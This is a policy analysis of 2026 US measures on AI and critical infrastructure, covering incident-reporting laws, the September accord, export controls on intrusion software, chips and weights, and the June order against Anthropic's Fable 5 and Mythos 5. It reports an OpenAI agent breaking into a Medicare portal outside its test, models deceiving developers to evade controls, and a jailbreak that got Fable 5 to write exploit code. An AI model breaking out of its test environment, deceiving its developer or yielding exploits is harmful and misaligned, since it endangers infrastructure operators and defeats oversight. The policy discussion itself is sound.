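If an agent shut down a regional grid on its own during a frost and 60 people died, the incident would meet the definition. If a criminal closely directed the model at each stage of the same attack, the model would have acted with human oversight, so the deaths would probably fall outside the definition unless the model had also escaped someone's control. SB 1047 would have covered both cases because it included models that gave precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. The difference matters because many attackers who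 use AI today still make the important decisions themselves.

The reporting rules also miss smaller warnings. Axios notes that existing state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face. Under SB 53, an incident generally has to involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come true. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have made developers report a model that acted without a user's request, if the behaviour was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Under that version, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Medicare break-in.

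### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed what the White House calls an accord on "super intelligence". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration was keeping to self-regulation. The one-page text asks each company for internal controls on its models, an internal safety team, outside audits or evaluations, and a board committee that follows up on problems. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* points out that the accord creates no enforceable federal requirements.

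Trump announced a coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said it would coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*). Given that task, its members may find it awkward to tell an American company to slow down. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the agency both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety.

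The accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and should announce a process for controls that ensure its models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees should also meet by then.

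The promise about unexpected access is the first federal commitment that directly addresses what happened in the Medicare portal. If an auditor had regularly checked OpenAI's logs for connections to outside systems, the company might have noticed that break-in before August.

The rest of the accord resembles the rules for company accounting. American law has required listed companies to have internal financial controls, an outside auditor and an independent audit committee since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the energy company Enron collapsed. Clayton knows that system well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. But Congress also created a board to inspect the auditors, because Enron's auditor had approved its accounts. Under the accord, the companies hire the AI auditors themselves, and no public body is responsible for checking the quality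 of their audits.

### A few developers or thousands of operators

The simplest argument for regulating developers is that there are few of them to oversee. Six companies signed the accord, while the United States has about 150,000 public water systems. The developers also have the money and engineers that small utilities lack, and a safeguard they add to a model applies to every customer. If someone asks a model to help map a water company's control network, the developer may be able to spot the request and close the account before the utility knows anything is wrong.

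The case for asking developers to take precautions is even stronger when an agent gets out of a developer's own test, as in the Medicare break-in. It makes little sense to ask every organisation with a website to guard against OpenAI's experiments while asking nothing of OpenAI.

However, developers can't control some risks. OpenAI can't change the factory-set password on a pump controller in Ohio, and it doesn't know whether a power company has tested its forecasting tool on a hard frost. Safeguards against hacking can also hinder defenders. Rules for developers can therefore replace only part of the rules for operators.

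Open-weight and foreign models weaken the case further. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the consultant Joseph Hoefer on two Chinese models: "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." A Chinese developer gains little from a good relationship with Washington, and nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

But the federal framework leaves out all open models, including American ones. An American company could apparently publish the weights of a highly capable model without going through the review. SB 53 has no such exemption, but it mostly requires disclosure and would not stop the release. If Haigh is right that open-weight models trail the frontier by some months, controlling closed models still gives operators some time, though the delay achieves very little unless they use it to patch their systems.

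State laws also face a federal challenge. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes an earlier executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to litigate over state AI regulation. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so either the department has to persuade a court to invalidate the law or Congress has to override it by statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

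Developers can reasonably say that 50 different safety laws would waste effort. So far the burden looks modest because New York copied much of California's law, though Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. If Congress replaced these laws with a weaker federal one, or with only the accord, developers would lose their only binding American duty to report serious incidents.

Critics disagree about whether the federal arrangements are too weak or too strong. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune that the country can't rely on "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than what the Biden administration did, according to Semafor. Both complaints can be true, because without a published rule, a developer may be able to ignore the government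 one month and have its launch restricted the next.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for legislation that would also bind the next administration. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the June order has already created a government test that shows when a model has become dangerous, which is what a mandatory system would need most.

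A classified test would be awkward to enforce, since a company facing a fine would want to see the evidence against it. Congress could require the NSA to publish the kinds of attack it tests for and the score that triggers a review, while letting it keep the test questions secret. In a dispute, a judge could examine those questions in private, as American courts already do with other classified evidence.

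## Export controls on intrusion software, chips and model weights

The June order and the September accord apply to developers that choose to cooperate with Washington. Export controls could have an effect abroad, because the US government can deny foreign companies American technology. Since 2013, officials have tried this with hacking tools, the trained parameters (weights) of the largest AI models, and the chips that train and run those models. The controls on hacking tools are the closest precedent for AI that can break into a power company, and they have been in place long enough to judge.

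### What counts as intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2015) that coordinate their export controls. They keep common lists of weapons and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members revise the lists by consensus every December, and each government then has to put the changes into its own law, though the group cannot punish one that doesn't. In December 2013 the group added tools for intrusion software to the dual-use list.

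The United States printed the agreed definition in the Federal Register (2015). To qualify, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products, or to defeat a device's protective measures. It must also do at least one of the following:

- extract data from a computer or other networked device, or change data on it;
- change the normal path by which a program runs, so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

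A note to the definition names smart meters among the devices, so it clearly extends to the electricity grid.

Wassenaar's members controlled the systems for creating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself. A researcher could therefore email a colleague a virus sample without a licence, but a company would need one to sell a platform for infecting phones.

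### Why researchers objected to the American draft

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles most export controls on dual-use goods. In May 2015 BIS proposed requiring a licence to export the new items to any country except Canada. Under the proposal, it would normally refuse a licence for anything that could exploit a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

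But people who defend computers exchange the same knowledge. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told BIS that his work on smart-grid devices had required confidentiality agreements with manufacturers. BIS exempted published research, but he could not publish what he had promised to keep secret. American law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States as an export, and many of his graduate students were foreign.

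Suppose Bratus and one of those students had found a flaw in a smart meter made in Germany. BIS said he could describe the flaw and its causes without a licence. But a manufacturer also wants to know whether an attacker could reliably exploit the flaw despite the meter's protections, and the draft controlled the knowledge of how to do that. Bratus might have needed one licence to send those details to Germany and another to discuss them with his student. BIS estimated that an application would take 58 minutes to prepare, not counting the wait for an answer, during which the meters would have stayed vulnerable.

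Bratus pointed out that the draft also seemed to cover malware sandboxes, the sealed environments in which defenders run captured malware to study it. Yet BIS had explained that the controls would not cover technology for malware designed only to damage or destroy infrastructure, because the definition concerned data and the way programs run. This gap was probably small, since an intruder in a power company would usually have to do something the definition covered before reaching the breakers. But it suggests that the drafters were thinking more about surveillance than blackouts.

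Some supporters of the controls thought researchers had misread them. Privacy International, a campaign group that wanted to stop companies selling spyware to repressive governments, argued in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the controls did not restrict research into software exploits, or even their sale. But Randy Wheeler, who ran the responsible division at BIS, said on a conference call covered by Threatpost that although people could study vulnerabilities freely, "development, testing, evaluating and productizing" of an exploit was controlled. This gave researchers who tested exploits for a living good reason to worry.

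The American drafting was part of the problem. EFF (2015), a digital rights group, noted that Britain had put the same agreement into law without affecting vulnerability reporting. Katie Moussouris, whose company ran programmes that rewarded people for reporting flaws, told The Christian Science Monitor that the drafters did not seem to understand how such reporting worked. Cisco, Google, Symantec and FireEye also objected, and Commerce withdrew the proposal in late July, according to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*. The comment period had closed days before.

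### Eight years from agreement to rule

The United States then went back to Wassenaar to change the list itself, and included Moussouris and other technical experts in the talks. In December 2017 the members exempted knowledge exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to whoever can fix it or analysing it with them, and added a similar exemption for responding to cyber incidents. They also changed the broad wording about operating or communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which describes an attacker's tools more closely and should leave out most sandboxes. Under the new text, Bratus could have sent the German manufacturer everything it needed.

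BIS adopted the amended controls in October 2021. Its *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021) says they cover items that people can use for malicious cyber activities. BIS's reasons for the controls now included actions that "disrupt, deny, or degrade networks" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Tightened on Cybersecurity Items*), which is closer to what infrastructure operators fear. The rule was delayed (Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022)) and took effect on 7 March 2022, eight years and three months after the Wassenaar decision. BIS revised it again that May in response to comments (KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022)).

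The rule came with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send these items to most countries without applying for a licence. It excludes most sales to the governments of countries such as China and Russia, and any sale where the exporter has reason to know that the buyer will use the item to break into systems without permission. Lawyers were more worried about the rule than researchers were. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) warned that the exception depends so heavily on the facts of each case that it helps with only a narrow set of exports. A two-person firm that tests water utilities for weaknesses may turn down foreign clients because it lacks the staff that a big security company has to work through the conditions.

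### Whether the controls reduced the trade

There is little good evidence that the 2013 export controls on intrusion software reduced sales. Nobody has reliable sales figures from before and after 2013, and most sellers and buyers want to keep their business secret.

Licence requirements can hurt individual sellers. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, which sold phone-hacking software to governments, so the company needed permission for each sale outside the EU. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, a rival that had already gone bankrupt, with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But Hacking Team's business passed to a successor, Memento Labs, and in 2025 the security company Kaspersky traced spyware used against organisations in Russia to Memento Labs.

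The wider market seems to have survived the controls easily. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment counted at least 74 governments that bought commercial spyware or digital forensics tools between 2011 and 2023, and most of those years came after the Wassenaar decision. Licensing can even give a sale official approval. Israel is not a member of Wassenaar but has its own export controls, and its defence ministry licensed foreign sales of the spyware Pegasus, which several governments used against journalists. The trade might have grown even faster without the controls, but the available evidence cannot show this.

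The case for export controls is weaker for infrastructure, because the most dangerous attackers write their own tools. The malware Industroyer cut power to part of Kyiv in December 2016, and American prosecutors later attributed it to officers of Russian military intelligence. A licence requirement for commercial hacking platforms would not have stopped them. Russia also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it can block any change to the control lists, while China, Iran and North Korea are not members.

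An older export control weakened security long after it was relaxed. In the 1990s the United States let companies export web browsers only with weak encryption. It dropped most of these limits in 2000, but many websites kept supporting the weak version for customers with old browsers. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make browsers use it and then read the traffic. American government sites were among those affected.

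### Model weights and entry 4E091

A frontier model can now write exploits, so it resembles a system for creating intrusion software. The Wassenaar controls probably do not cover it, however, because they apply to software "specially designed" for that purpose, and a general-purpose model has many other uses. A model trained specifically to break into industrial controllers might be covered. But American export controls generally do not apply to published software, so the developer could avoid them by putting the weights online.

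In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration created an export control specifically for AI models. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, added entry 4E091 to the American control list. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California's SB 53. A training run that size would take about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips three months at 40% of their theoretical speed. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with an exception for those from the United States and close allies.

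In its official summary, BIS limited the control to "advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Open-weight models were exempt at any size, and so were closed models less capable than the best open one. This was sensible, since a licence requirement achieves nothing once anyone can download an equivalent. But it also meant the control would have covered less and less as open-weight models improved.

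Entry 4E091 would have done little about an intruder with an ordinary customer account. Someone in Mexico who asks a model in Virginia to map a water network receives text, while the weights stay in Virginia. Licensing also does little to prevent theft of the weights, because a thief would not apply for an export licence. The diffusion rule dealt with theft indirectly, through security conditions for certain approved data centres abroad. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) dates those conditions to January 2026.

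The AI diffusion rule was never tested, because BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, that it would not enforce it (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025)). According to Kharon, BIS said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". These complaints were mostly about chips and diplomacy, but BIS abandoned the control on model weights too. It formally deleted that control, 4E091, in November 2026. By then Commerce had used a different power to restrict access to two finished Anthropic models.

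### Renting chips in another country

BIS has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose quickly among the importers of the best American chips, and that companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips appeared to be free to rent time on them.

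An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the same one that deleted 4E091, is meant to stop this. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Subsidiaries count too. The limit is 12 million in "total processing performance" (TPP), which for a chip is roughly

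TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate from TechCrunch, about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Nvidia's specifications for the newer B200 imply a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit would equal about 330 B200s. It would probably equal fewer than 100 chips of the Rubin generation.

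This is a tight limit for training frontier models. A company that rented 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, at the same 40% of theoretical speed. The diffusion rule had allowed companies to export more than twice as much computing power without a licence if the export qualified as a low-volume order, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

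Using a finished model takes far less computing power. In AISI's Zero Energy test, a successful attack with GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168. If an H100 rents for about $3 an hour, $168 covers 56 hours on one chip, and 750 chips could do the equivalent of more than 300 such attacks a day. The comparison is rough, because a developer's price differs from its computing cost and nobody outside OpenAI should have that model's weights. But a group that had obtained a comparable model could attack many utilities while staying well below the limit.

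Enforcement depends on suppliers knowing their customers' customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, the exporter is presumed to have known of the forbidden use. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several linked sites. The duty also continues after the sale, so a Malaysian data centre that already owns its chips needs a licence before it starts providing a Chinese company with more than the limit (National Law Review, 2026). Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. BIS can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, usually unpublished, to tell it that a named export now needs a licence.

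Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for the chips whatever their use, unless the buyer belongs to an American company and the supplier files monthly reports. The data-centre control exempts computing power used only for systems that recommend products or content, so a Chinese online shop can still rent American chips to recommend products.

American policy on chips has been inconsistent. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get approval to sell chips such as the H200 directly to China. Ten months later, the bureau restricted renting out such chips from Malaysia.

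### Who wrote the November rule

The announcement from BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. That seems likely, since an agency rarely says that someone else wrote its regulation.

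BIS has decades of licensing experience and employs semiconductor specialists. The Treasury knows how to trace ownership through layers of companies, which is useful when the rule depends on where a customer's parent company is headquartered. Still, the text has gaps that an experienced licensing office might have closed. WilmerHale notes that it never defines "remote access" and does not identify the prohibition that makes a licence necessary for existing data centres. BIS's announcement does not mention CISA, the Energy Department or any other agency that works with infrastructure operators.

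The legal basis is also open to dispute. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such services, but Congress has not passed the bill. BIS now says that many of these arrangements have needed a licence since 2023, when it banned exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

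The EPA got into trouble with water utilities in much the same way, by reading a new duty into existing text. But BIS is in a stronger position, because Congress exempted export controls from the usual requirement of public comment and from most of the ordinary grounds for suing an agency. BIS could therefore put the rule into force three days after making it public, and it is taking comments until 19 January 2027. No other track has produced a binding rule with such reach so quickly, though the affected companies had almost no chance to point out mistakes before it took effect.

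### What delay is worth to a utility

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the November rule's stated purpose is to stop companies in the embargoed countries from using American chips to train advanced models. Johnson links the rule to growing concern about what AI can do in hacking and in designing biological weapons. The rule would protect infrastructure only if having fewer chips led to weaker or later models, attackers used those models, and operators used the extra time to improve their defenses.

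There is some evidence for the first step. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But in January 2025 DeepSeek released an open-weight model, R1, that matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests, a little over four months after OpenAI first showed o1. The gap might have been even smaller without the controls. Meanwhile, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad and smugglers brought in others, so the effect of strictly enforced controls is still unknown. Enforcement also needs other countries' help, since Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment for producing advanced chips. The United States has sought wider cooperation through a declaration on supply chains.

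Limits on future computing power do not protect a utility from an attacker who has already downloaded a capable model. Supporters can reply that the aim is to delay attackers' access to the next one, and that even imperfect controls might be worth having for that reason. If the controls kept each new generation of models from attackers for six months, a power company that used the full 70 days NERC allows for dealing with a security patch could still complete the cycle twice in that time. If developers gave American defenders each model first, as the June order encourages, the defenders would get a similar head start with every generation.

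The benefit would be uneven, though. Six months is plenty of time for a cloud company to fix its own software, but it is little use to operators waiting for NERC's network-monitoring standard, which some need not meet until October 2030. Many water utilities also run controllers that the manufacturer stopped supporting years ago. Nobody will patch those, so the utilities have to disconnect them or find the money to replace them.

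## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never before forced a frontier model off the market. It withdrew the order after 18 days, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

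### Four days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use its models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who says the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

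Officials were already uneasy about Glasswing. It started in April with 12 American technology and financial firms whose systems support critical infrastructure, then added about 40 American software companies. The administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic afterwards told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Some press accounts named SK Telecom, which denies any such link. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials considered export controls then but held off after Anthropic cut the company's access.

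Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a way to prompt the model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called the administration.

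Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that colleagues had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. David Sacks said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to act and that the administration had then reluctantly issued the order (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). The accounts agree that officials first asked for a withdrawal and didn't get one.

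Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It was an is-informed letter, in which he threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. The first relief came on 26 June, when a second letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the named organisations as American ones that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change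 the list "at any time".

The version with fewer safeguards became available again before Fable 5, which stayed under export control. This sequence is understandable, because officials could vet a list of organisations but not the general public.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments. No statute or published rule imposes these duties on Anthropic's competitors.

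Foreign defenders waited longer for access. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international Glasswing partners on 30 June. National Law Review wrote in July that Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions, although the licence requirement had ended.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that it will reach a military-intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia.

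The second provision fits the order badly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has normally used is-informed letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This letter covered every foreigner in the world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce could answer that a spy can open an account under any nationality. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that fear to justify a worldwide rule.

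It is even less clear that Anthropic was exporting anything. The order relied partly on the "deemed export" rule, which treats sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The rule requires a "release" of the technology, but Fable 5 users only receive answers to their questions and never see the model's weights or code.

BIS had taken that view itself. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions since, and the opinions were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote. In 2016 BIS added that potential access to a technology does not alone count as releasing it. The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in Congress, would also be unnecessary if BIS already had this power.

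Commerce could reply that access to a model might eventually give away something close to the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. However, the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could also use a theory suggested by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, that individual answers might count as controlled technology if someone needs them to develop a controlled item. That theory seems more promising for a model that writes working exploits. But Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular answers, and he named no item that they would help to develop.

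The order had a firmer basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, because the weights and architecture together make up the whole working model. BIS could also have revived entry 4E091, which was still in the regulations in June, but that control did not cover ordinary users.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires before the department identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global (2026)).

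A lawsuit could have settled some of this. Legion LegalTech, a startup that had built its litigation software on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and other laws. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The government therefore never had to defend its theory of remote access in court, and could use it again.

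### Two accounts of the danger

Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak revealed nothing special. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, called the vulnerabilities minor and previously known. The company later reported that three less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities: its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

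Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability-disclosure expert who helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls, read Amazon's report and largely agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask all the time. Her expertise gives her view weight, though Anthropic showed her the report.

The government has published no account of its own, but unnamed officials gave reporters two reasons. They told Axios that other models did not pass the bar Mythos had set, so the administration did not consider them national security threats. An official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a graver version of Amazon's finding, describing a workaround that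 opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic flatly denies this.

The official's second reason suggests that officials feared the model itself at least as much as the jailbreak. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had few safeguards to bypass and went only to chosen partners. If the jailbreak had been the only problem, banning Fable 5 until Anthropic fixed it would have been enough.

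At the July hearing, Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which is in another part of the Commerce Department. The public knows CAISI's view only through Anthropic, which claims that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order. But Anthropic naturally chose the most flattering finding to repeat, and strong safeguards could still be too weak for a model that is good enough at hacking.

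The public evidence on the jailbreak favours Anthropic, but Anthropic's comparison covers only the results in Amazon's report. It cannot show what a patient attacker might have got from Fable 5 with variations on the same method. The officials have a better case about the model than their silence suggests. Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the line, had led its rivals in AISI's April test, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. The security researcher Peter Girnus remarked that a company that describes its product as "a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

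Some critics suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it tried to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the export order. In August, a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The ruling concerned only the Pentagon's measures, so it is little evidence of Commerce's motives. Without published reasons for the export order, outsiders can't rule out a grudge.

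### What the order could and could not stop

No other rule on AI, American or European, could have taken Fable 5 off the market that week. The federal review under the executive order of 2 June was voluntary and had not yet been set up. California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and the European Commission would not gain its enforcement powers over such models until August. The letter led to the shutdown in under five hours, about a day after Jassy spoke with Bessent.

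But Anthropic could comply so quickly only because the model ran on servers it controlled. The Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 the next day, and a US government order could not have recalled them.

The order also worked partly by accident. It restricted foreigners, so it did not bar American criminals from using Fable 5, even with the jailbreak. They lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. If developers respond by building reliable nationality checks, the next such order will not cut off American users, including any who want to break into an American water company.

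Anyone could check compliance with the total shutdown by trying to log in. A ban that applied only to foreigners would be far harder to check, because Commerce would have to rely on Anthropic's records of who its users were and on each customer to keep its foreign staff away from the model.

Technical expertise was a weak point, since BIS specialises in licensing and its chief pointed to others for the technical assessment. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said that is-informed letters don't need their formal approval. The Energy Department works with utilities every day and would have been well placed to ask which grid operators were using the models, and for what.

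Other developers learned little about which model abilities would trigger restrictions. BIS could have published a technical threshold in its control-list category for new technologies, as Mayer Brown suggests, so that every company would know which abilities worried the government. Instead, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary process. He said this weeks after OpenAI had agreed to limit its release of GPT-5.6, so it can't explain that decision, but the next developer to face a similar choice will know about it.

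### The cost to defenders and allies

For two weeks, American organisations that protect infrastructure could not use Mythos 5, though Anthropic's older models kept working. The interruption probably mattered little to a utility that checks for patches every 35 days, as NERC requires. It mattered more to companies searching widely used software for flaws, because attackers did not have to pause. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws went unfound.

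Anthropic's new classifier remained a drawback after the order ended. The company admits that the classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8. A big bank in Glasswing can use Mythos 5 instead, but a two-person firm that secures small waterworks will probably have to use the version that refuses more.

Allies had more reason to complain, because a British hospital had the same status under the letter as a Chinese spy agency. At the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". According to MeriTalk, a later Congressional Research Service report found that the shutdown had renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American AI.

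Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, go further and present the release of GLM-5.2 as a response to the order. That is hard to believe, because nobody can train such a model so quickly. At most, the order gave Z.ai a better sales pitch, as it did for a Japanese developer that advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that a ban on foreign nationals would lock most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. This overstates the problem, because many of those engineers are now American citizens or permanent residents, and the rule doesn't apply to them.

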